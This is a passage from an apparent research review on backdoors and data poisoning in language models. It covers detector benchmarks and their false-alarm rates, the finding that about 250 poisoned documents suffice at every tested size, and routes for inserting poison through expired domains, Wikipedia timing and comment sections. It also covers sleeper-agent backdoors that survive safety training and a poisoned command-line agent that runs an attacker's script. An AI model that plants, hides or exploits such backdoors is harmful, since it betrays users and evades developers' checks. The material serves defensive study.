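The paper also reports no results for clean models on the insecure-code test. This test could easily raise false alarms because it tries ten candidates, each on 20 coding prompts. Suppose a clean model writes 2 insecure programs out of 20, and each program has an independent 10% chance of being insecure regardless of the text before it. At least one candidate would then more than double that count about 36% of the time. Real outputs are not independent, so the actual rate could be quite different.

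Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT, an older method that reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner. BAIT's figures equal 12/13 and 10/13, but the paper lists only 12 models in each group, so they seem to include an extra model and the real gap may be smaller. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, because its running time grows with vocabulary size.

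Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 outputs from the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise, not the full scanner, so it doesn't give a detection rate. But the scanner's later steps can only rank strings the model has leaked.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

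### False alarms when backdoors are rare

The scanner raised no alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, its real false alarm rate could still be as high as 20.6%, at 95% confidence. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Let $\pi$ be the share of models that have a backdoor, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Then

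$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and someone scans 10,000 models. A scanner with an 88% detection rate would find about 9 of the 10 backdoored models. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
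| 5% | 500 | 1.7% |
| 20.6% | 2,058 | 0.4% |

For half of a detector's flags to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, a tester would have to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm. A high AUROC can't replace this test, because it averages performance over all thresholds, while an auditor scanning thousands of models can use only the strictest ones.

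A flag is more useful if it comes with a candidate trigger, because the auditor can try the candidate on new prompts, where an effect due to chance will usually disappear. This check makes a false alarm rate of 1% more tolerable. But it can't rule out phrases that really change a clean model's behavior, such as the "natural" trojans that models learn from ordinary data.

### The TrojAI rounds

The largest tests of detectors were in TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on hidden models without an internet connection, so nobody could inspect the models by hand. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which let them tune a detector to the hidden test set. NIST kept another set in reserve to check for this. The organisers also reduced the number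 of example models they gave teams, and some later rounds provided only one clean and one backdoored model.

The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability $q$ that a model has a backdoor, and $y$ is 1 if it has one and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is

$$-\big[y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)\big].$$

This scoring rule heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores but not their ability to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The programme later made AUROC its main measure.

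The large language model round of April 2024 shows the difference between the two measures. Two teams had an AUROC of 1.00, so their detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. Their cross-entropies were 0.32 and 0.28, which means the detectors typically gave the correct answer a probability of only about 73% to 76%. An auditor would still need some models already known to be clean or backdoored to set the threshold.

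These two detectors used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistics in the parameters. It is fast, but it worked best on small models with clean references available. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew, although it takes much more computation.

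In five earlier language rounds, on tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions, the best AUROC from trigger inversion was between 0.92 and 0.95. The triggers in the 2024 round were unusually easy to find, because the models would complete a trigger phrase after its first word, so the perfect scores in that round don't mean that backdoors are easier to find in large language models. Reese and colleagues still consider finding backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because the models accept so many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract ideas.

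### Recovering a trigger

Khilar reviews an earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which gradient-guided searches recovered triggers from the open model Pythia with a recall of only about 0.16, which the organisers found comparable to sampling sentences at random. In a 2024 competition, entrants searched for secret suffixes that made Llama-2-7B models comply with harmful requests. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, so the competition tested trigger recovery but could not measure false alarms.

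Khilar's own method recovers part of a trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. Let $\Delta W_l$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted model's weights at layer $l$, and $x_l(k)$ the internal representation of token $k$ when it reaches that layer in the original model. In simplified form, the method computes

$$\sigma_l(k)=\lVert \Delta W_l\,x_l(k)\rVert, \qquad z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)},$$

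where $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity across pairs of clean fine-tuned models. A high $z_l(k)$ means that this fine-tuning changed the model's response to token $k$ unusually strongly. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and returns the top token that is made of letters and at least three characters long. It therefore can't find a trigger made entirely of digits or punctuation.

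Khilar made the test harder by also training the models on decoys, harmless phrases that share some wording with the trigger, and finding a decoy didn't count as a success. The 14 successes out of 14 come from only six trigger designs, each used to train two or three models. Even if each design counts as one independent test, zero failures in six tests would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39%. The two models also have only about 360 million parameters each.

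Khilar also tested whether the scores could flag a model. The basic version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different procedure from the reference models. Adjusting the scores for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor. If a detector's clean reference models were all trained in one way, it may flag a model for an unfamiliar training procedure instead of a backdoor.

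Other weight-based detectors flag backdoored adapters without recovering a trigger. Khilar cites some with a perfect AUROC, but they are trained on adapters already labelled clean or backdoored. One needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each original model. In another study, the AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows the payload and wants to find a trigger defined by meaning, such as a belief that the year is 2028. Their methods find a vector that produces the payload when added to the model's activations, then compare it with features from a sparse autoencoder to work out what the vector represents. The methods recovered triggers from simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning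 to train a backdoored model to output its own trigger. An auditor would still have to test that trigger, since a clean model given the same training might also output one.

### Ranking prompts and noticing activation

Activation-matched fine-tuning produces neither a verdict nor a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts with a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't activate the backdoor, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The auditor then compares the two models on other prompts. With $h_l$ for the activations at layer $l$, the suspicion score of a prompt is

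$$s(x)=\sum_l\Big[1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big].$$

A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn. Prompts related to the trigger may also score highly, which gives the auditor a clue. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of prompts, even though they lacked the obsessive style that activates the backdoor.

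The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the method's rankings with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The method scored 0.40 to 0.85, and random rankings scored 0.16 to 0.31. This is useful evidence, but the researchers deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers, and an auditor's own prompts might contain nothing so close.

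Even a clean model has a highest-ranked group of prompts. The study's cut-off marks roughly the top 5% of groups, about 26 of the 518, so a group above the cut-off isn't enough to flag a model. The study measures how well the ranking points to a known backdoor. Measuring how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a backdoor would require a separate test on clean models.

The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Two of the eight models came from the 2024 competition, and prompts containing their secret suffixes stood out very clearly. But an arbitrary suffix has no related topics, so an auditor who doesn't know it can't approach it through similar prompts.

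A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, can detect when a backdoor is being triggered. One version subtracts the average activations on one set of texts from those on a contrasting set to get a direction $w$, then scores a new prompt by $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the prompt's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which such probes predicted when a backdoored "sleeper agent" was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting texts contained no information about the trigger.

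Those tests used prompts that activated the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an auditor normally has no such prompts, so a probe would mainly help while the model is in use. Even then, if one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real activation.

A probe that works on one backdoor may also fail on another. Reese and colleagues found that linear probes could detect trojan behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers. But the probes' performance depended significantly on how the training data introduced the payload. The runtime defence BEAT also did much worse on different models and a different backdoor than in its developers' tests.

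### Whether planted backdoors resemble real ones

None of these detector tests used a model that a real attacker is known to have backdoored. Even the models researchers downloaded were mostly built for research. The measured detection rates therefore apply to real attacks only to the extent that the planted backdoors resemble the ones an attacker would make.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested backdoor detectors by changing how intensely a model trains on poisoned data. They first ran three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. The detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0% to 17% of the clean ones.

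The researchers then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small model used for classification, using two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three levels of training intensity. They ran the same three detectors on these models. In 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, both lighter and heavier training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the most extreme case, on hate-speech data, a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%.

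The detectors miss backdoors for different reasons. Two search for a trigger by following the model's gradients. After light training, the model is less confident in the attacker's label when the real trigger is present, so a search that finds the trigger may still not recognise it. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, and wrong guesses no longer guide the search towards it. The third detector learns from example models what backdoored weights look like, and heavy training produced weights unlike any of its examples.

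Detectors can fail even on moderately trained models. PICCOLO, one of the search-based detectors, caught 81% of the backdoored TrojAI models but almost none of the moderately trained backdoored models on film reviews. An average over a large benchmark can hide failures like this. The study covers only classifiers, so it doesn't show how much training intensity matters for detecting backdoors in generative models.

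Yan and colleagues argue that researchers usually choose settings that plant a strong backdoor efficiently, while an attacker may prefer a weaker one that is harder to find. This can bias a test, as in TrojAI's large language model round, which accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. Reese and colleagues report a test of the four best detectors on 12 models that NIST had left out, which had weaker backdoors. All four detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 on the official models, but the worst fell to roughly chance on these 12.

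The results were more reassuring in an earlier question-answering round. Most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, while official models had to score above 0.75, yet the median detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05. So weak backdoors are not always harder to detect, but testers should still include them because an attacker who gets many chances may not need a high ASR.

The training method can also make a test unrealistically easy. TrojAI trained many of its smaller models from scratch but fine-tuned all its large language models because of the cost. Fine-tuning from a shared original makes weight analysis easier, because a detector can compare a model's weights directly with the original's. This comparison is realistic for a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model, but less so for a new model with no clean original.

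Microsoft's scanner relies on the model memorising poisoned examples, and half the examples used to plant the main test backdoor were poisoned. A pretraining attack might use only a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning, so it is not known whether a model would memorise so few documents well enough for the scanner to work.

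Pretraining may also produce a different internal pattern. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. The paper identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model and language. These backdoors seem to reuse parts of the model that already control language, whereas the scanner looks for a trigger that the model processes almost separately from the prompt.

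This comparison doesn't show that the scanner would miss the Gaperon backdoors. A trigger can reuse existing heads and still attract little attention from the rest of the prompt. Switching language is also a different payload from repeating a fixed phrase. The Gaperon models would be a good test of the scanner because their triggers are known and their backdoors do not come from fine-tuning.

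## How far results on small models carry over to large ones

Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and most of the other experiments described so far used models of about that size or smaller. Many also used adapters to plant the backdoors. Hu and colleagues note that the largest deployed models are orders of magnitude bigger than the ones they could afford to pretrain. The largest models also go through more stages of training. Researchers therefore have to forecast from small models, and their forecasts depend heavily on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data.

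### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022 for making the best use of fixed computation, so the smallest model saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models with different seeds at each of these poison levels, for a total of 72 models.

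The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, over four times the threshold for success. The backdoors also appeared after the models had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model

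$$250\times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%.$$

The share for the smallest model is about 22 times as large.

In a set of experiments that took less compute, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training halfway through and planted a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also started from three different checkpoints, the last trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. With the learning rate held constant, four batches of purely poisoned text were enough for a high ASR each time.

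Besides the total number of poisoned examples, their share of each batch had some effect. The model needed more of them when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. The researchers suggest that the number of separate training updates containing poison also matters. A real attacker's documents would be spread thinly through a web crawl, so these effects should make little difference in practice.

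Fine-tuning gave similar results. For the harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Souly and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples, their best-fitting formula is

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, reaching an attack success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a summary of their data rather than a law. One of these models, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

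GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama for the same harmful payload. The reason is unknown because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service trains models. For the backdoor that makes a model switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the dataset. On the smallest dataset, lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Developers rarely train small and large models at the same learning rate, so a count measured on one model may not apply to another, even if the amount of clean data makes no difference.

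### Why count and rate give opposite forecasts

Suppose a model trains on $D$ tokens and each poisoned document has $L$ tokens. The poison rate $r$ and the poison count $k$ are related by

$$r=\frac{kL}{D}, \qquad k=\frac{rD}{L}.$$

If an attack needs poisoned documents to make up a fixed share of the training data, the attacker has to write more of them as the data grow, and large models are safer. If it needs only a fixed number of them, the attacker's work stays the same, and large models may be at greater risk because a larger crawl takes in more pages where an attacker could place the documents.

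The table shows how far apart the two forecasts are. The last column assumes that every model needs the poison rate that worked on the smallest one. The last row is a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, also trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed at a rate of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
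| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |
| 1 trillion (invented) | 20 trillion | 0.000002% | 417,000 |

For this backdoor and these model sizes, the experiment rules out the need for a fixed rate of poisoned documents. At a fixed rate, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed more than 2,000 such documents even if the smallest model had needed only just over 100, but 250 were enough.

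The rate does matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose compared with matched clean models. The relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the poison rate,

$$\Delta\approx C\,r^{a}.$$

A simple argument predicts that the exponent $a$ should be 2. Training on clean data brings a model to a smooth minimum of the loss. A little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $r$, and near the minimum the loss increases with the square of that distance. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and both $a$ and $C$ changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues propose that this happens because rare examples carry much of the information in the data, which breaks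 the assumption of smoothness. Because $a$ and $C$ change with model size, a tester can't measure the exponent on one small model and use it to predict the damage to a large one.

This is consistent with the result on backdoors. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the payload, however much clean text there is. When corrupted text has no trigger, clean text about the same kinds of input can counteract it, so the corrupted text's share of the training data matters. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

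### What changes when the model gets bigger

Studies of scale often seem to disagree because they hold different variables fixed. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data along with the model size but kept the number of poisoned examples the same. Their trend therefore combines two effects that may work against each other, because a larger model may learn from fewer examples while more clean text may dilute the poison. They separated the two effects only in the extra runs with half and twice the data.

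Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, and found that the attack on their command-line agents became stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Keeping the training data fixed measures the effect of size more cleanly, but developers normally train larger models on more data.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) kept the poison rate fixed as the data grew, so their larger models saw more poisoned text. This text favoured one company over a competitor, and they tested whether the model gave a higher probability to sentences favouring that company. The only trigger was the topic. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all their models on datasets of the same size, which kept both the number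 and the rate of poisoned examples constant across models.

| Study | Parameters | Clean data in larger models | Poison in larger models | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | More | Same count, lower rate | About the same |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same | Same count and rate | Stronger |
| Graf and colleagues, before fine-tuning | 65 million to 1.3 billion | More | Higher count, same rate | Stronger at the lowest rate, flat at the highest |
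| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Same | Same count and rate | Stronger on two of three datasets |

Graf and colleagues report enough combinations of model size and poison rate to compare models that saw similar amounts of poison. Their 65-million-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.01% and their 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both saw between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. The poison raised the smaller model's preference for the favoured company by 9.5 percentage points and the larger model's by 11.1. With ten times as much poison in each, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. In both pairs, the total amount of poison predicts the effect much better than the rate does.

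Another pair of models fits less well. The one with 150 million parameters was trained on 600,000 poisoned tokens and its score rose 16.0 points, while the one with 1.3 billion was trained on 520,000 and its score rose 11.2 points. The scores come from 60 test questions, 20 for each of three pairs of companies, so a gap of 5 points could easily be noise. Clean fine-tuning reduced the effect, most of all in the larger models, so a trend measured right after pretraining can reverse before anyone uses the model.

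### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Bowen and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes, using 24 open-weight models from eight families. They trained adapters on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, and estimated how the amount of bad behaviour learned depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters. On a dataset that weakens safety training, a model with ten times the parameters scored about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, assuming they used natural logarithms. The relationship was also statistically significant for political bias.

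Neither of those datasets has an explicit trigger. Only the third contains a clear backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives a particular year. Larger models seemed to learn this backdoor somewhat better too, but the trend was not significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.13). The paper is good evidence that larger models learn bad behaviour faster from a little poisoned data, but only suggestive evidence that they are easier to backdoor.

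In one family, Gemma 2, the larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour and the bias than the smaller ones, the reverse of the overall trend. The trend for the code backdoor becomes statistically significant when Gemma 2 is excluded, but the researchers chose to exclude it after seeing its results. They suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because its developers used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, or because its smallest version is unusually vulnerable.

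Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four commercial models through OpenAI's service. Most did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were poisoned. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so the results can't extend the trend across model sizes. They do show that the same poisoned data can plant a backdoor in one commercial model but not in another from the same company.

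The effect of model size can reverse depending on the payload, which is what the attack makes the model do. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) added 100 poisoned examples to the training data of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, so that a trigger phrase would make them classify negative text as positive. The paper reports that the model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these mistakes as the smallest one. Bowen and colleagues point out that the paper's other attack, which made the models produce useless answers, worked less well on the largest model than on the two smaller ones.

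*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters for two sizes of Qwen 2.5, with between 3 and 50 poisoned examples in the training data. The 7-billion-parameter version needed fewer poisoned examples to learn the backdoor than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. However, the smaller model's results come from a single training run at each number of examples, and two models from one family can't establish a general trend.

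In their survey of attacks on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that success depended strongly on the particular model and showed no steady trend with size. The clearest difference from earlier work was in backdoors planted in one language and activated in another. Earlier researchers had reported that these backdoors transferred almost perfectly in larger models, but they failed to transfer at all in any of the small models that Li and colleagues tested. Perhaps small models don't connect languages closely enough for the backdoor to carry over. The models also differed in other ways, so size may not be the whole explanation.

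PoisonBench and PoisonForge, the two benchmarks that compared many model sizes, didn't find a consistent trend with size either. The results are reasonably consistent with each other if larger models learn more from each poisoned example on average but the attack, payload or model family can outweigh the effect of size. In that case, the average trend is a poor guide to how any one large model will respond to poisoning.

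### Getting poisoned documents into the training data

The pretraining experiments assume that the attacker's documents reach the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether an outsider could make that happen in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on the lists had expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

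Carlini and colleagues examined Wikipedia as a source of training text. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but datasets often use a periodic copy of the site, which keeps whatever each page contained when it was copied. Pages were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed an edit to be copied before anyone reversed it. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers and recommended copying pages in random order or waiting for editors to correct them. The maintainers of six of the ten image datasets they also examined have since added checks that a downloaded file matches the original. The estimates may therefore overstate how easy these attacks are now.

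Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training dataset. This implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of Dolma. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of the newer Dolma 3 at only 0.067% of documents, so the same attacker would control about 0.004% of that dataset. The two estimates of Wikipedia's share are for different versions of Dolma and use different units, so they aren't strictly comparable. But even 0.004% is more than 20 times the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model.

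Graf and colleagues studied a much wider route, public comment sections. They estimated the chance that a comment on a random web page ends up in a training dataset by multiplying three probabilities:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}}\approx 0.13\%.$$

The first comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. For the others, the researchers inserted text into saved copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran them through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3. At this rate, getting 250 documents into the dataset would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

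That number could be too high because it includes attempts on pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. Among pages with comments, about 4% of attempts would succeed, so about 6,300 attempts might be enough. The number could also be too low because it doesn't account for the many sites that moderate comments or block automated posting.

A more serious problem is that the inserted comments were much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need to insert about 8,400 comments, which would take more than 6 million attempts on random pages. We can't tell from the existing experiments which matters. Until someone varies the length of the poisoned documents, a tester shouldn't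 treat 250 comments as equivalent to 250 documents.

The kind of poison also affects whether it survives data processing. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish used in denial-of-service attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's answers. Gibberish, the simplest payload to plant in an experiment, may therefore be one of the harder ones to get through a real training pipeline.

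Some deliberately misleading text has already reached a training dataset. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Some of these tools generate endless mazes of pages to waste a crawler's time, and one serves code and text with deliberate errors. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites serving such output in the first half of 2026. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset, and found one page from an earlier crawl. They expected about one, because Common Crawl had stored 36 of that site's pages in the crawls they searched, and FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of such pages.

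Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence about filters, because none of this text was a backdoor and they didn't train a model on it. The code with deliberate errors passed a public filtering pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. Text from the same service passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the pipeline. They also tested poisoned data from three published attacks, and each passed the filters at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of the matching clean data. These filters check whether a document looks like normal text or code, and poisoned documents often do. Commercial developers may use stricter filters, but they don't publish them.

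### Forecasts for models nobody has tested

The 250-document result leaves some room for the required count to grow. At every size, the minimum lies somewhere above 100 and at or below 250. At most, then, it grew by a factor of 2.5 while the training data grew by a factor of about 22, which corresponds to

$$k\propto D^{\,0.30}, \qquad \text{because } \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 21.7}\approx 0.30.$$

If that worst case for the attacker continued up to the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, the attack would need about 900 poisoned documents. The number might also stay constant or fall. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on the amount of clean data to dilute an attack like this one. Runs with 150 and 200 poisoned documents would narrow the range considerably.

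The calculation assumes that nothing changes except size and data. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The best evidence on such training comes from Gaperon, whose German backdoor worked at every model size despite trillions of training tokens. But its developers used about a hundred times as many poisoned documents, so the result doesn't show that 250 would be enough. Many recent models also go through a middle stage of training on higher-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how this stage affects poisoning. Some models use a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token, but Souly and colleagues tested only models that use the whole network.

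The 250-document figure is even harder to carry over to a different payload. Any gibberish counts as success in that experiment, so the model has to learn very little. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the experiment gives no reason to think 250 documents could plant a backdoor that finds and leaks private data. Hu and colleagues used a similar total amount of poison, spread over 2,500 documents, and their largest agent ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That agent had also gone through post-training, so the payload may not account for the whole difference.

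A backdoor's failure on small models is particularly weak evidence that larger models are safe. Testing whether backdoors transfer between languages only on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters would have led to the conclusion that they don't. Defences can get worse as models grow, like the adapter detector that was perfect on small models but much weaker on larger ones. A backdoor that works on a small model is a good reason to test a larger one, but backdoors that fail on the small model and defences that succeed on it still have to be tested at the larger size.

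## Whether backdoors survive later training, and how they are tested in agents

Souly and colleagues measured their 250-document backdoor at the end of pretraining, but few people use a model in that state. Developers then fine-tune it on sample conversations and train it on people's preferences. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Someone may later merge the model with another, for example by averaging their weights, or compress it to run on a smaller machine. All of these steps change the weights, so they may remove a backdoor that worked just after planting or strengthen one that barely worked.

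Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a first-order approximation to explain how clean training data can weaken a backdoor without containing the trigger. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload, and let $L_c$ be the loss on the developer's clean data. A training step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\nabla L_c(\theta)$, so

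$$L_b\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_c(\theta)\big)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_b(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_c(\theta).$$

Clean training weakens the backdoor as a side effect if the product of the two gradients is negative, but leaves it intact if the product is near zero, however well the model learns its new task. Clean data does not guarantee a negative product, so only a test can show whether a particular round of training weakens the backdoor.

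### Early evidence that backdoors survive

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then put the models through safety training. They tried fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived, and were more persistent in larger models.

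According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training could backfire by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the model looked safe in evaluation but still had the backdoor. A tester who tried only approximate triggers would have concluded that the training had worked. Reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour also failed to remove a backdoor that made a model write insecure code. In one configuration, the model wrote insecure code slightly more often after this training, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or the result of better coding ability.

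The attacker in *Sleeper Agents* controls the fine-tuning, so the study gives little evidence about an attacker who can only put documents on the web. A 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this weaker kind of attack by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. The resulting behaviours survived fine-tuning and preference training. But 0.1% is about 600 times the poisoning rate for the largest model in the 250-document study, and the behaviours were still chatbot text rather than actions taken by an agent.

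### From poisoned pretraining to a finished agent

Hu and colleagues extended this work to an agent that writes commands for a computer's command line. They built models of three sizes from scratch, using Alibaba's Qwen3 design, and pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. All the later training data were clean, consisting of more than 140,000 examples for fine-tuning, 9,369 pairs of responses for preference training, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

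The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a message attached to a task. After each stage, the researchers gave the model about 1,000 triggered prompts and drew 32 responses to each. The table gives averages over three training runs, and every column except the last shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses contained the payload.

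| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Finished agent, one attempt |
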